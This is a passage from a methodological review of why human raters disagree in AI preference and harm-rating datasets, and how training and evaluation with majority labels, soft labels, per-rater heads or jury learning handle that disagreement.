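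|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Contested values | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

The 57% is a share of pairs that the researchers selected because the scores conflicted, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings, or even among repeated ratings. Estimating that would require the number of exact repeats that received similar scores, which the paper doesn't report.

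The link between content and cause also comes partly from how the researchers classified conflicts. They called a conflict a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about that content, so greetings were almost certain to be classified that way. A developer loses little by discarding ratings of greetings such as "Hi there!". None of the 25 non-attitudes concerns a contested value, although Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the problem matters most for value-laden questions.

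Some of the repeats may come from the same occasion. In PRISM, several models answered a rater's opening message, but each later message received two replies from the same model, which the rater scored together. Short replies will sometimes be identical. Several of the published examples are remarks from the middle of a conversation, which hardly anyone would type identically in two separate chats, so the rater probably saw the matching replies side by side. Two different scores would then suggest careless use of the slider more than an unstable opinion. Kirk and colleagues warn that slider ratings add noise within a person because they take more mental effort than choices. The greeting is a better example because it received three scores, and a model gave at most two replies on one screen, so the scores can't all have come from the same screen.

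### Different wordings of a harmful request

The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), allows a test of framing, which means changing the wording of an item but not its substance. In it, 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 pairs of ratings, each pair from one person. In 240 of these (35.7%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

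A careful rater should produce many of these gaps, because similar prompts could differ in harm by design. Li and colleagues had used an AI model to write 11 versions of each request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected up to two of them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that four of their seven pairs differ in harm. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, while the other concerns teenagers of 14 to 16. By the definitions in Ghafouri and colleagues' appendix, about 106 of the 240 gaps ran in the direction they expected.

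That leaves three pairs they treat as equivalent. On these, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. It is hard to see what value system would produce that gap, but raters on average scored the first wording 15 points higher, so they may have seen a real difference between ignoring alarms and suppressing an automatic shutdown. Only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. The test is evidence that wording can change some people's ratings, but three pairs are too few to estimate how often.

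### Were the inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave lower harm scores. The less consistent half averaged 13.2 points below the more consistent half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If this is right, the errors in unreliable ratings don't cancel out, and including those ratings makes a dataset more permissive.

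The measure behind these figures doesn't use repeats, however. It groups different prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compares the spread of a rater's scores within a theme with the spread in random sets of that rater's scores:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance within a theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the same size}}$$

A rater who carefully separates mild prompts about self-harm from severe ones will give a wide range of ratings within that theme and may therefore count as inconsistent.

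The top of the scale creates a further problem. Suppose two raters agree completely about which of eight prompts are worse, but the strict rater scores each prompt 40 points higher than the lenient rater does, up to the limit of 100. The lenient rater gives the four milder prompts 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the four worst 50, 60, 70 and 80. The strict rater gives the milder prompts 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the worst 90, 100, 100 and 100. If the four worst prompts form a theme, the lenient rater's inconsistency is 0.19 and the strict rater's is 0.04, though neither has contradicted themselves. If the four milder prompts form a theme, the lenient rater's inconsistency is still 0.19, but the strict rater's is 0.28. The ceiling could therefore produce part of the correlation if most themes contain many prompts with high scores, but probably not all of it.

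Lenient raters may also just have different values. If so, removing them would leave only the views of the stricter half of the population and lose the legitimate disagreement that the paper is meant to preserve.

### Labels that flip

The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation described in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority vote, counting scores above the midpoint as "harmful". They drew from all raters, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half.

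Labels from the consistent half of the raters differed from the labels from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts, and labels from the inconsistent half differed on 11. The headline figure is 18.6%, but 17 out of 150 is 11.3%. The headline figure may combine the two counts, which total 28, or 18.7%.

Dropping the consistent raters also gives the nearest thing to a baseline. It flips 11 labels, which means that much of the effect of dropping the inconsistent raters comes from halving the pool. Close votes often flip by chance. On a prompt that 55% of people call harmful, two independent panels of five will reach opposite majorities 48% of the time. Drawing many panels reduces this noise, but a fair test would compare the 17 flips with the number that result from removing random halves of the raters.

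### Inattention and richer noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention isn't the only reason raters contradict themselves, because the conflicts persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. But a rater can pass a check and still be careless ten minutes later. In one of their examples, a chatbot repeated the user's message word for word and received scores of 91 and 50, which suggests carelessness. The slower responses in the kidney study are stronger evidence that people also waver when they are trying.

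Another objection is that raters are inconsistent but statistics can handle it. A developer could extend the Bradley–Terry model with a reliability parameter for each rater and a difficulty parameter for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such a model might fit the data, but point out that a developer should respond differently to each cause of inconsistency, by dropping non-attitudes, asking a better question where people construct their answers, and fixing the interface where it confuses them. This is a good reply, since a noise parameter can't show a developer that the instructions need rewriting. They also argue that standard noise models can't easily handle errors that lean towards leniency, but this is less convincing because of how they measured the lean.

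They also admit that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters by these measures produces better reward models. In Kreutzer and colleagues' translation experiment, keeping only the most self-consistent raters hardly improved the reward model, which is a reason for doubt.

Planned repeats are cheap, and we would learn more from them than from searching old datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank the other raters. If a rater gives the same answer 70% of the time, the estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

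## Datasets with several raters per item: why people disagree

Repeated ratings of an item by the same person show how consistent that person is. To study how people differ, researchers need several people's individual ratings of the same item, which developers rarely publish.

It takes many raters per item to tell mistakes from real differences in preference. Suppose everyone who paid attention would choose reply A, but each rater slips 10% of the time. Three raters will then split two to one on 27% of items. If instead a third of people prefer B and nobody slips, three raters will split on 67% of items. A single two-to-one vote fits both cases, so it doesn't show whether the dissenting rater made a mistake or preferred the other reply. With 100 raters, slips would produce about 10 votes for B and a real minority about 33, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart.

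Even 100 votes don't show why a third of people chose B. Those people may have different needs from the rest, or they may share a misconception about tenancy law. To find out which, researchers have to study the contested items, change the question or look at who the raters are.

### Ten causes of disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the individual ratings behind two datasets and analysed a sample of the disagreements. MultiPref has four raters per comparison. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons, each with three to five raters who scored both replies from 1 to 5. A comparison counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of comparisons diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. Strong conflicts, in which some raters found one reply significantly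 better and others found the other significantly better, were less common. They made up 15% of the comparisons set aside for testing in MultiPref and 12% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 random diverging comparisons in each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new ones from each to check that they applied the list in the same way. One comparison could have several causes, so the shares add up to about 160%:

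| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| | Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| | One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
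| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

In one example of underspecification, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One reply introduced itself as a robust server, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Raters disagreed about style when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one reply took 356 words while the other took 53. They disagreed about refusal when a user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one reply declined while the other complied. In the example of an error, a user wanted an efficient way to find a generator of a group in number theory. One reply named an algorithm for factoring numbers, and the other named a method for listing primes. Neither method finds a generator by itself, but only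 a rater who knows the mathematics would notice.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual tastes and readings of the task, and that treating them as noise is a mistake. The examples make this plausible, but the share of disagreements assigned to each cause is a rough estimate. The samples are so small that a share of 20% could easily be off by ten percentage points. The three coders also disagreed fairly often about why the raters had disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2).

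A bigger problem is that the "errors" class covers faults in the replies, which some raters missed or minded less than others did. The list has no entry for a rater who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button, so the study can't support the claim for which Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank cite it, that fewer than 25% of disagreements are pure annotation error. If a careless click makes raters disagree about a long reply and a short one, a coder will probably attribute the disagreement to length.

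Coding comparisons after the fact can't establish why raters disagreed. The researchers didn't ask the raters for their reasons, and they coded only comparisons that divided people. Replies often differ in length even when raters agree. Showing that length causes disagreement would require finding that lengths differ more in divided comparisons than in unanimous ones, or changing the length and seeing whether the votes change.

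Following each rater across many items gives better evidence that raters apply different standards. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters compared writing by reasoning and non-reasoning models. One favoured the reasoning models in 70–80% of comparisons on most qualities, while another chose them overall only 36.7% of the time. Their comments suggest that they noticed the same features but cared about different ones, such as clarity of narrative or emotional immediacy. For six of the seven, judgments on at least one quality agreed fairly closely with their overall choice (a kappa of 0.47 to 0.83). Random answers wouldn't produce this pattern, but it would also appear if raters picked a favourite first and then rated it higher on every quality.

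### When several replies are acceptable

A vote can also split when nobody objects to either reply. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) handles this by separating the set of answers that a rater finds reasonable from the one they pick when they have to choose. Leaving errors aside, let $\theta_A$ be the share of raters who accept only reply A and $\theta_{AB}$ the share who accept both. If a fraction $f$ of the second group picks A, then

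$$P(\text{choose A}) = \theta_A + f\,\theta_{AB}$$

Suppose 60% of people choose A in the landlord example. That could be because 60% accept only A and 40% accept only B, or because 20% accept only A and the other 80% accept both and toss a coin ($0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$). In the second case A would satisfy everyone, so the 40% of votes for B don't reflect a real conflict.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often people accept more than one reply. They chose Malaysia because its ethnic, religious and regional groups often see the same question differently. For example, some people would say the country became independent in 1957, when Malaya did, and others would say 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

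Twenty Malaysians judged AI replies to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, with three replies and three raters per prompt. Raters marked each reply as acceptable or not, with a short reason, and could accept all of them or none. They accepted more than one reply 70% of the time. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each accepted by at least two of the three raters, so a developer who kept only one reply per prompt would have discarded another that most raters accepted.

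The 79% of prompts with two or more majority-approved replies is close to what chance would produce. Raters accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, the figure would have been about 80%. It therefore shows that these raters were easy to satisfy, not that the extra replies expressed distinct cultural viewpoints. The raters' written reasons are better evidence of distinct viewpoints. On a prompt about speaking Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted practical advice, and two also accepted a reply about the tension between national identity and office norms.

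Chua and colleagues also report that choosing one winner per prompt distorts the overall results. The reply labelled A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although a majority of raters accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, so the tie-breaking rule could explain much of A's lead.

Their main argument is that a forced choice always produces a winner, so it can create the agreement that RLHF assumes. By the same reasoning, it can create disagreement when two people who like both replies happen to pick different ones. The logic is sound, but the study had no group of raters who had to choose, so it can't show how often either happens. People who accept two replies may also still prefer one, since raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* often preferred one of two replies with equal scores. Developers should ask about acceptability if they only need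 to avoid bad replies, but they still need comparisons to find the best one.

### What raters' backgrounds show

If people disagree because of their values or experience, raters with different backgrounds should vote differently. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduces DICES, the dataset best suited to testing this. It consists of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In its more balanced part, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the usual three to five.

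*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these conversations, in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The history of racist violence in the United States readily explains the gap. It is about 2.5 times its standard error, which would be good evidence of a real difference if the researchers had chosen the conversation in advance, but they picked it as an illustration.

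Homan and colleagues combined both parts of DICES, with 252 raters and about 101,000 ratings, and found no clear effect of race or gender alone across all conversations. Some combinations of the two did seem to matter. For instance, East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe. However, the data include only 24 East Asian raters, men and women combined, so a few unusual individuals could greatly affect that estimate.

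A model that used only the identities of the rater and the conversation explained 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The small increase shows only that group membership adds little once the model accounts for the individual rater. Groups may still differ considerably, because the first model gives each rater a personal tendency to say "unsafe", and that tendency already includes anything the rater has in common with their group.

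PRISM, with raters from 75 countries, covers more of the world but offers a weaker test. As Jha points out, only one person rated each conversation, so nobody can compare two people's ratings of the same reply. Kirk and colleagues instead compared how groups ranked the 21 chatbots. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, and llama-7b fell seven in Asia. Some of this variation is chance, because rankings based on random samples of 100 participants also varied a lot. Some may reflect what people talked about, because rankings changed with the type of conversation and groups chose different topics. Older people, for example, were more likely to discuss elections and travel.

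*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. The authors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The model magistral-medium came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. Participants again chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have judged the models on different tasks.

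Datasets can also hide differences between people if the replies are too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example that some people struggling with a loss would like a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but raters can't express this preference if every reply is secular. When the AI models they tested wrote four replies, in 60–80% of cases none expressed traditional values, or none put security above self-expression. They found the same lack of variety in PRISM. When they offered 15,000 people in five countries AI-written replies selected to cover a range of values, people's choices differed widely, including within each country. Part of this spread is probably noise, since each person's score on a value was based on only a few choices.

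*PLURAL* (2026), a newer collection, also criticises PRISM for its Western slant. The small differences between groups in older datasets may therefore understate how much people would disagree if they had a real choice.

### Groups differ, but individuals are hard to predict

Several teams have tried to predict raters' individual answers from their backgrounds, mostly without success. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, added demographic information to a model that predicted how each rater would label toxic comments, and its predictions didn't significantly improve. The fallacy in the title is assuming that what is true of a group's average is true of its members. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), models given each rater's ID usually did better than models given the rater's demographics. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025)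 found that demographics helped little except on political opinion questions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. In most of its datasets, short descriptions of a rater's values worked better than demographics.

These results are compatible with the large gap in the lynching example. Of the 48 Black and White raters, 25 called the conversation unsafe, so guessing "unsafe" for everyone would be right about 52% of the time. Guessing "unsafe" for Black raters and "not unsafe" for White raters would be right 67% of the time. Even on this item, where the two groups differ unusually strongly, race accounts for only about 11% of the variance in votes, and the rest is variation within each group.

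Group differences may also appear only on certain items, in which case an average over all items would hide them. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of offensive or hateful comments, using more than 300 features of the text along with the raters' traits. In two of the datasets, no trait mattered by itself once the model allowed for differences between individual raters, but combinations of traits and text features did matter. In one dataset, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. In another, there were signs that women judged comments containing slurs about prostitution more harshly than men did.

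Searching for combinations also produces false positives. When Maurer and colleagues split one dataset's raters into two groups that had similar backgrounds and had judged the same comments, only about half of the effects appeared in both groups. Another apparent effect, involving Hindu raters and comments full of slang and misspellings, seems to have arisen because Hindu raters happened to receive more of those comments. A developer should therefore test any claim about how a group rates on new raters from that group before using it.

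### Whose views a majority label drops

Majority labels do the most harm when the same group is consistently outvoted, because that group's view can disappear from the data altogether. They do little harm to raters who are outvoted on some items and in the majority on others.

Whose view is outvoted depends on which raters the developer hires. If five people like the White raters in DICES voted on the lynching conversation, a majority would call it unsafe 25% of the time, compared with 83% for five people like the Black raters. A developer with the usual five raters would get a single label and couldn't tell from it that the groups disagree.

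Kirk and colleagues tested how it matters who is hired to rate chatbots by letting groups of Americans from PRISM pick a favourite chatbot for everyone. When 100 men chose, people who weren't men tended to be less satisfied than when a representative sample chose. When 100 White people chose, average satisfaction in the whole population was slightly higher than with a representative sample, but people who weren't White were worse off. No choice suited everyone, since even the most popular chatbot had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among the four or so they saw.

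Expertise also affects how people label. In DICES, safety experts and the crowd's majority gave different labels to 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these (30% of all conversations), the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". Using the majority label discards many warnings from the people who write the safety rules. The experts may have seen dangers that the crowd missed, or they may just apply stricter rules.

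Summary results can hide such differences. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref and got the same order from experts' votes as from crowdworkers' votes, because the disagreements mostly cancelled out in the averages. Jha estimates that with ten models in the same range, changing the raters would change at least one model's rank 86% of the time. Averaging protects a reward model less, since it learns from the individual labels.

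Quality checks can remove minority views before the votes are counted. To find unreliable raters, Homan and colleagues looked for unusually frequent disagreement with other raters, suspicious speed and repetitive answers. They reviewed each case by hand before excluding 31 people. An automatic filter based on disagreement alone would remove sincere dissenters along with careless raters.

### How much disagreement would remain

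Nobody has a good estimate of how much disagreement is rater error. Aroyo and colleagues say they can't yet separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes and poor task design, even with 104 raters per conversation. Their scoring rule may have added some error. It counted a rater as calling a conversation unsafe if they answered "yes" to any of 16 questions, so a 1% chance of a mistaken "yes" on each would produce a false "unsafe" about 15% of the time.

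Clearer questions would remove some disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), AI models that classified texts disagreed with people, and with each other, mostly on the texts that also divided people. This suggests that the texts or the instructions were ambiguous, since a difference in values between two human raters wouldn't obviously make models disagree. In the study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, about a fifth of the comparisons that divided raters had an unclear prompt. Developers can't rewrite what users ask, but they can tell raters more about who is asking and why. That would probably also settle some disputes about length and technical detail.

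At least 66% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 54% in HelpSteer2 remain after excluding every comparison with an unclear prompt or a faulty reply. Most of these concern style or refusals. A rule such as "prefer the shorter reply" would make raters agree more, but only by telling them what to answer, and users would still want different things. Differences in taste and values are therefore probably the largest part of the remaining disagreement. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, because some of these votes may come from raters who would answer differently next week.

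An experiment could separate these possibilities better than further coding. A developer could show half the raters the tenant's question as written, and tell the other half that the tenant has already decided to leave and needs to send the email today. If only the first half is divided, the question was unclear. If both halves are divided, the developer could repeat the comparison after a week and ask raters for their reasons. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collects raters' comments in its image-safety dataset. Raters who vote the same way again and give a sensible reason probably want different replies.

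## Classifier experiments: training on the majority label or on every label

Even if most disagreement is genuine, a model may not learn more from individual labels than from majority labels. Researchers first tested whether it does with classifiers that detect offence, hate or emotion in short texts. Raters can judge such texts quickly, so collecting several labels per text is affordable.

### Four ways to learn from a split vote

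Suppose two of five raters call a joke about children in restaurants offensive. The usual method keeps only the majority label, "not offensive", and trains the classifier to bring $q$, its predicted probability that the joke is offensive, as close to 0 as possible.

Soft-label training keeps the share of raters who said "offensive", here 0.4. The loss is the cross-entropy between the raters' shares and the model's probabilities:

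$$L = -0.4\log q - 0.6\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.4$, so the ideal output is 40%. Showing the model the joke five times, once with each rater's label, gives the same loss on average. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared soft labels with showing one label at a time on images. With all the raters' labels available, both had a calibration error of 0.019, against 0.082 for majority labels. With only a few raters per image, showing one label at a time worked better than soft labels.

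A soft label records how many raters disagreed but not which ones. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept that information by giving each rater a separate output:

1. A shared network (BERT, a small language model) turns the text into a list of 768 numbers.
2. For each rater, a separate output layer, or head, turns those numbers into a probability that this rater would say "offensive".
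3. During training, only the heads of raters who labelled the text count towards the loss. For the joke, five heads have the targets 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. All five also adjust the shared network.
4. For a new text, every head gives an answer, and the majority of those answers is the final label.

This works only if each rater has labelled many texts. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed a method for datasets in which thousands of people label a few texts each. One network receives the text, the rater's identity and the rater's groups (such as gender, race and politics), and predicts that rater's answer. Like a film recommender, it fills gaps in what it knows about one person with data from similar people. The developer then chooses a jury:

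1. The developer sets the number of seats and the characteristics of the person in each seat.
2. The software draws matching raters from the dataset at random and predicts how each would judge the text.
3. It takes the majority of their answers, or the average if the answers are scores.
4. It repeats this for many juries (100 in the experiments) and returns the median result.

Suppose the two raters who objected to the joke are parents, the other three aren't, and the model predicts that 70% of all parents in the dataset and 20% of everyone else would object. In a jury of two parents and three others, a majority would call the joke offensive 28% of the time, so the verdict is "not offensive". With four parents and one other, that rises to 70%, and the verdict becomes "offensive".

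| Training method | Target for the joke | Ideal output |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0 | 0% chance of "offensive" |
| Soft label | 0.4 | 40% chance of "offensive" |
| One head per rater | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | Two heads answer "offensive", three "not offensive" |
| Jury learning | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, each with a description of the rater | "Not offensive" with two parents on the jury, "offensive" with four |

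### Predicting the majority

Training on individual labels could help even a developer who only wants to predict the majority label. Davani and colleagues point out that different panels judge different texts, so two posts containing the same insult can receive opposite majority labels. A model trained on those labels then has to learn from contradictory examples, even if each rater was consistent.

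They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labeled for hate speech by at least three of 18 raters. The table compares each model's final predictions with the majority label. Precision is the share of flagged posts that the majority called hateful, recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time (minutes) |
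|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| Separate network for each rater | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Shared network, one head per rater | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 |

Separate networks did worst, probably because each learned from only one person's labels. The model with heads beat the majority-label model by 2.2 points. But the majority-label model flagged about 40% more posts than the raters' majority had, while the model with heads flagged about the right number, so raising the majority-label model's threshold might have closed some of the gap.

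On GoEmotions, a set of about 54,000 Reddit posts that 82 raters had labelled for emotions, the heads did better on two of six emotions and worse on four, with largely overlapping ranges. Some raters had never marked a given emotion as present in the training data, so their heads had no positive examples of it. When Davani and colleagues used only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, the heads did better on four emotions, though the ranges still overlapped. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) handles sparse labels by grouping raters who tend to agree and modelling each group, and reports better results than modelling either majority labels or individual raters.

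Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, report much larger gains from soft labels. On the Gab posts, soft labels raised one model's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "hate" and "not hate") from 48.6 to 72.3. But a model that always answered "not hate" would score about 47.8, so their majority-label model had learned almost nothing, although Davani and colleagues had trained a working one on the same corpus. The gain therefore shows that soft labels avoided a failed training run, but it is little evidence of how they compare with a good majority-label model. On a dataset of irony, where the majority-label models worked better, soft labels gained 2.6 points with one network and 4.2 with another. On abusive messages to chatbots, where raters disagreed less, majority labels scored higher with one of the two networks, 61.2 to 49.0.

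A more careful comparison found no advantage in training on every label. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether its comments were sexist. They trained each of two small networks in three ways, with majority labels, with soft labels and with one head per rater. Average macro-F1 was between 0.751 and 0.755 for all three. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) likewise found little difference in macro-F1, although soft labels slightly improved calibration.

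Bazaid and Zubiaga also gave GPT-5.6 Terra the raters' definition of sexism and a few labelled examples, without training it further. The model scored 0.799 on the combined test set, against 0.771 for the better of the two networks trained on majority labels. The choice of model seems to have mattered more than the choice of label. Between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms, many of them on religious advice about modesty, while the small networks more often missed implicit sexism.

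### Predicting individual raters

Gordon and colleagues trained their jury model on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 raters had scored each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4. On new comments, a standard classifier's predictions differed from individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average. The average difference was 0.81 for a model given the raters' groups but not their identities, and 0.61 for one given both. Most of the improvement came from adding the raters' identities, which fits the earlier finding that backgrounds poorly predict individual answers.

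The standard classifier was less accurate for some groups of raters than for others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while the jury model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62. The jury model also predicted the average score of a ten-rater panel more accurately, with an error of 0.27 points compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

The researchers asked moderators of online communities to fill the 12 seats of a jury. In the 16 juries analysed, the share of non-White members was 2.9 times that among the original raters. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on more divisive comments. Some of these reversals may come from the change of model rather than the choice of jury. A cleaner test would use the same model to compare each jury with one that had the original raters' make-up.

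Jury learning makes the developer's choice of jurors visible but doesn't ensure that it is fair. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that picking racist jurors would produce a racist classifier, and they want organisations to publish their juries' make-up. The method also requires raters to disclose personal details, which an attacker might be able to recover.

### Scoring without a single correct label

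Testing a model against majority labels rewards it for matching the majority, even if it is meant to represent other people too. Two other kinds of score avoid this. Soft evaluation compares the model's probability for each label with the share of raters who chose that label, often using the Manhattan distance. For a yes-or-no question, this distance is $2|s - q|$, where $s$ is the share of raters who said yes and $q$ is the model's probability of yes. Per-rater evaluation counts how many of the raters' individual answers the model gets wrong.

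Here is how the four methods would score on the joke if each had learned its target well, with the majority-label model giving a 5% chance of "offensive":

| Model | Against the majority label | Manhattan distance | Per-rater error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label (5%) | Right | 0.7 | 40% |
| Soft label (40%) | Right | 0 | 40% |
| One head per rater | Right | 0 | 0% |
| Jury with four parents | Wrong | Depends on the jury | 0% |

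The first three models get the same majority score, which also counts the jury's verdict as an error even though the jury did what its designer intended. The soft-label model has the same per-rater error as the majority-label model because it also gives one answer for all raters.

Rankings of real systems can change just as much. EXIST 2023, a contest on detecting sexism in tweets with six raters per tweet, used both majority and soft evaluation (*AI-UPV at EXIST 2023*, 2023). Bazaid and Zubiaga note that the team that won under majority evaluation came 14th to 16th under soft evaluation. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier whose AUC (the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one) fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once labels from outside the majority counted. Yet *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) reports that most papers proposing ways to learn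 from disagreement still tested them against a single label per item.

Per-rater scores also depend on how researchers average them. If they pool all labels, a person who labelled 2,000 texts counts a hundred times as much as one who labelled 20. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) instead computes a score for each rater and averages those, so that a model can't score well by accurately predicting only the most prolific raters' labels.

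Soft scores can mislead when each text has only a few raters. Suppose 10% of people would find a text offensive. A panel of three will unanimously call it inoffensive 73% of the time. A model that predicts the correct 10% has an average Manhattan distance of 0.29 from the panel's labels, while an overconfident model that predicts 0% scores better, with a distance of 0.20. Cross-entropy would on average be better for the correct 10%, but a single confident mistake can make it arbitrarily large.

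This problem affects one of Bazaid and Zubiaga's main results. Soft labels mostly brought their models closer to the raters on contested comments and moved them further away on unanimous ones. Some of the extra distance on unanimous comments may come from models correctly reflecting the views of people who weren't on the panel. If 20% of people would call a comment sexist, all three members of a panel will still say "not sexist" 51% of the time.

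None of the models could reliably pick out the comments that divided raters. The best reached an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing and about 0.6 for a simple model based on word frequencies. This is a serious weakness if a platform wants to send contested comments to human moderators.

Which items raters disagree on may also depend on how they are asked to judge them. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), students judged 720 pairs of chatbot replies, once by scoring each reply and once by choosing between them. The sets of items with strong disagreement in the two formats overlapped by only about a quarter. Each item had just two raters, so chance probably explains some of the mismatch, but a soft label from one format may not predict disagreement in another well.

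### The 2025 shared task

The largest recent test without majority labels is a contest called Learning with Disagreements. Its 2023 edition covered subjects such as misogyny and hate speech. Almost all systems trained on the raters' disagreement, and the top two used soft labels (*SemEval-2023 Task 11*, 2023). The next edition attracted 15 teams (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). Its four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. Teams could predict the share of raters who gave each answer, each rater's individual answer, or both.

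The three best systems all predicted individual answers first and then combined them into shares. The top two showed large language models examples of each rater's earlier labels. The winning team found that these examples helped a great deal, while demographic details made almost no difference. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), the paper from the second-placed team, also reports that this approach produced competitive soft labels.

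The irony dataset, with 506 raters in nine languages, shows how much the choice of score matters:

| System | Manhattan distance | Per-rater error |
|---|---|---|
| Winner (Opt-ICL) | 0.422 | 28.9% |
| BoN Appetite | 0.466 | 41.4% |
| Most frequent answer every time | 0.518 | 31.6% |

BoN Appetite predicted the raters' shares better than the simple baseline did, but it was much worse at predicting individuals. Predicting how a particular person will judge irony remains difficult. Even the winner beat the baseline by less than three percentage points on individual answers, and no other team was significantly better than the baseline.

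The contest can't show how these systems would handle new raters, because every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data. It also didn't score systems against majority labels, so it doesn't show whether modelling individual raters leads to better yes-or-no decisions.

### Hateful or merely offensive

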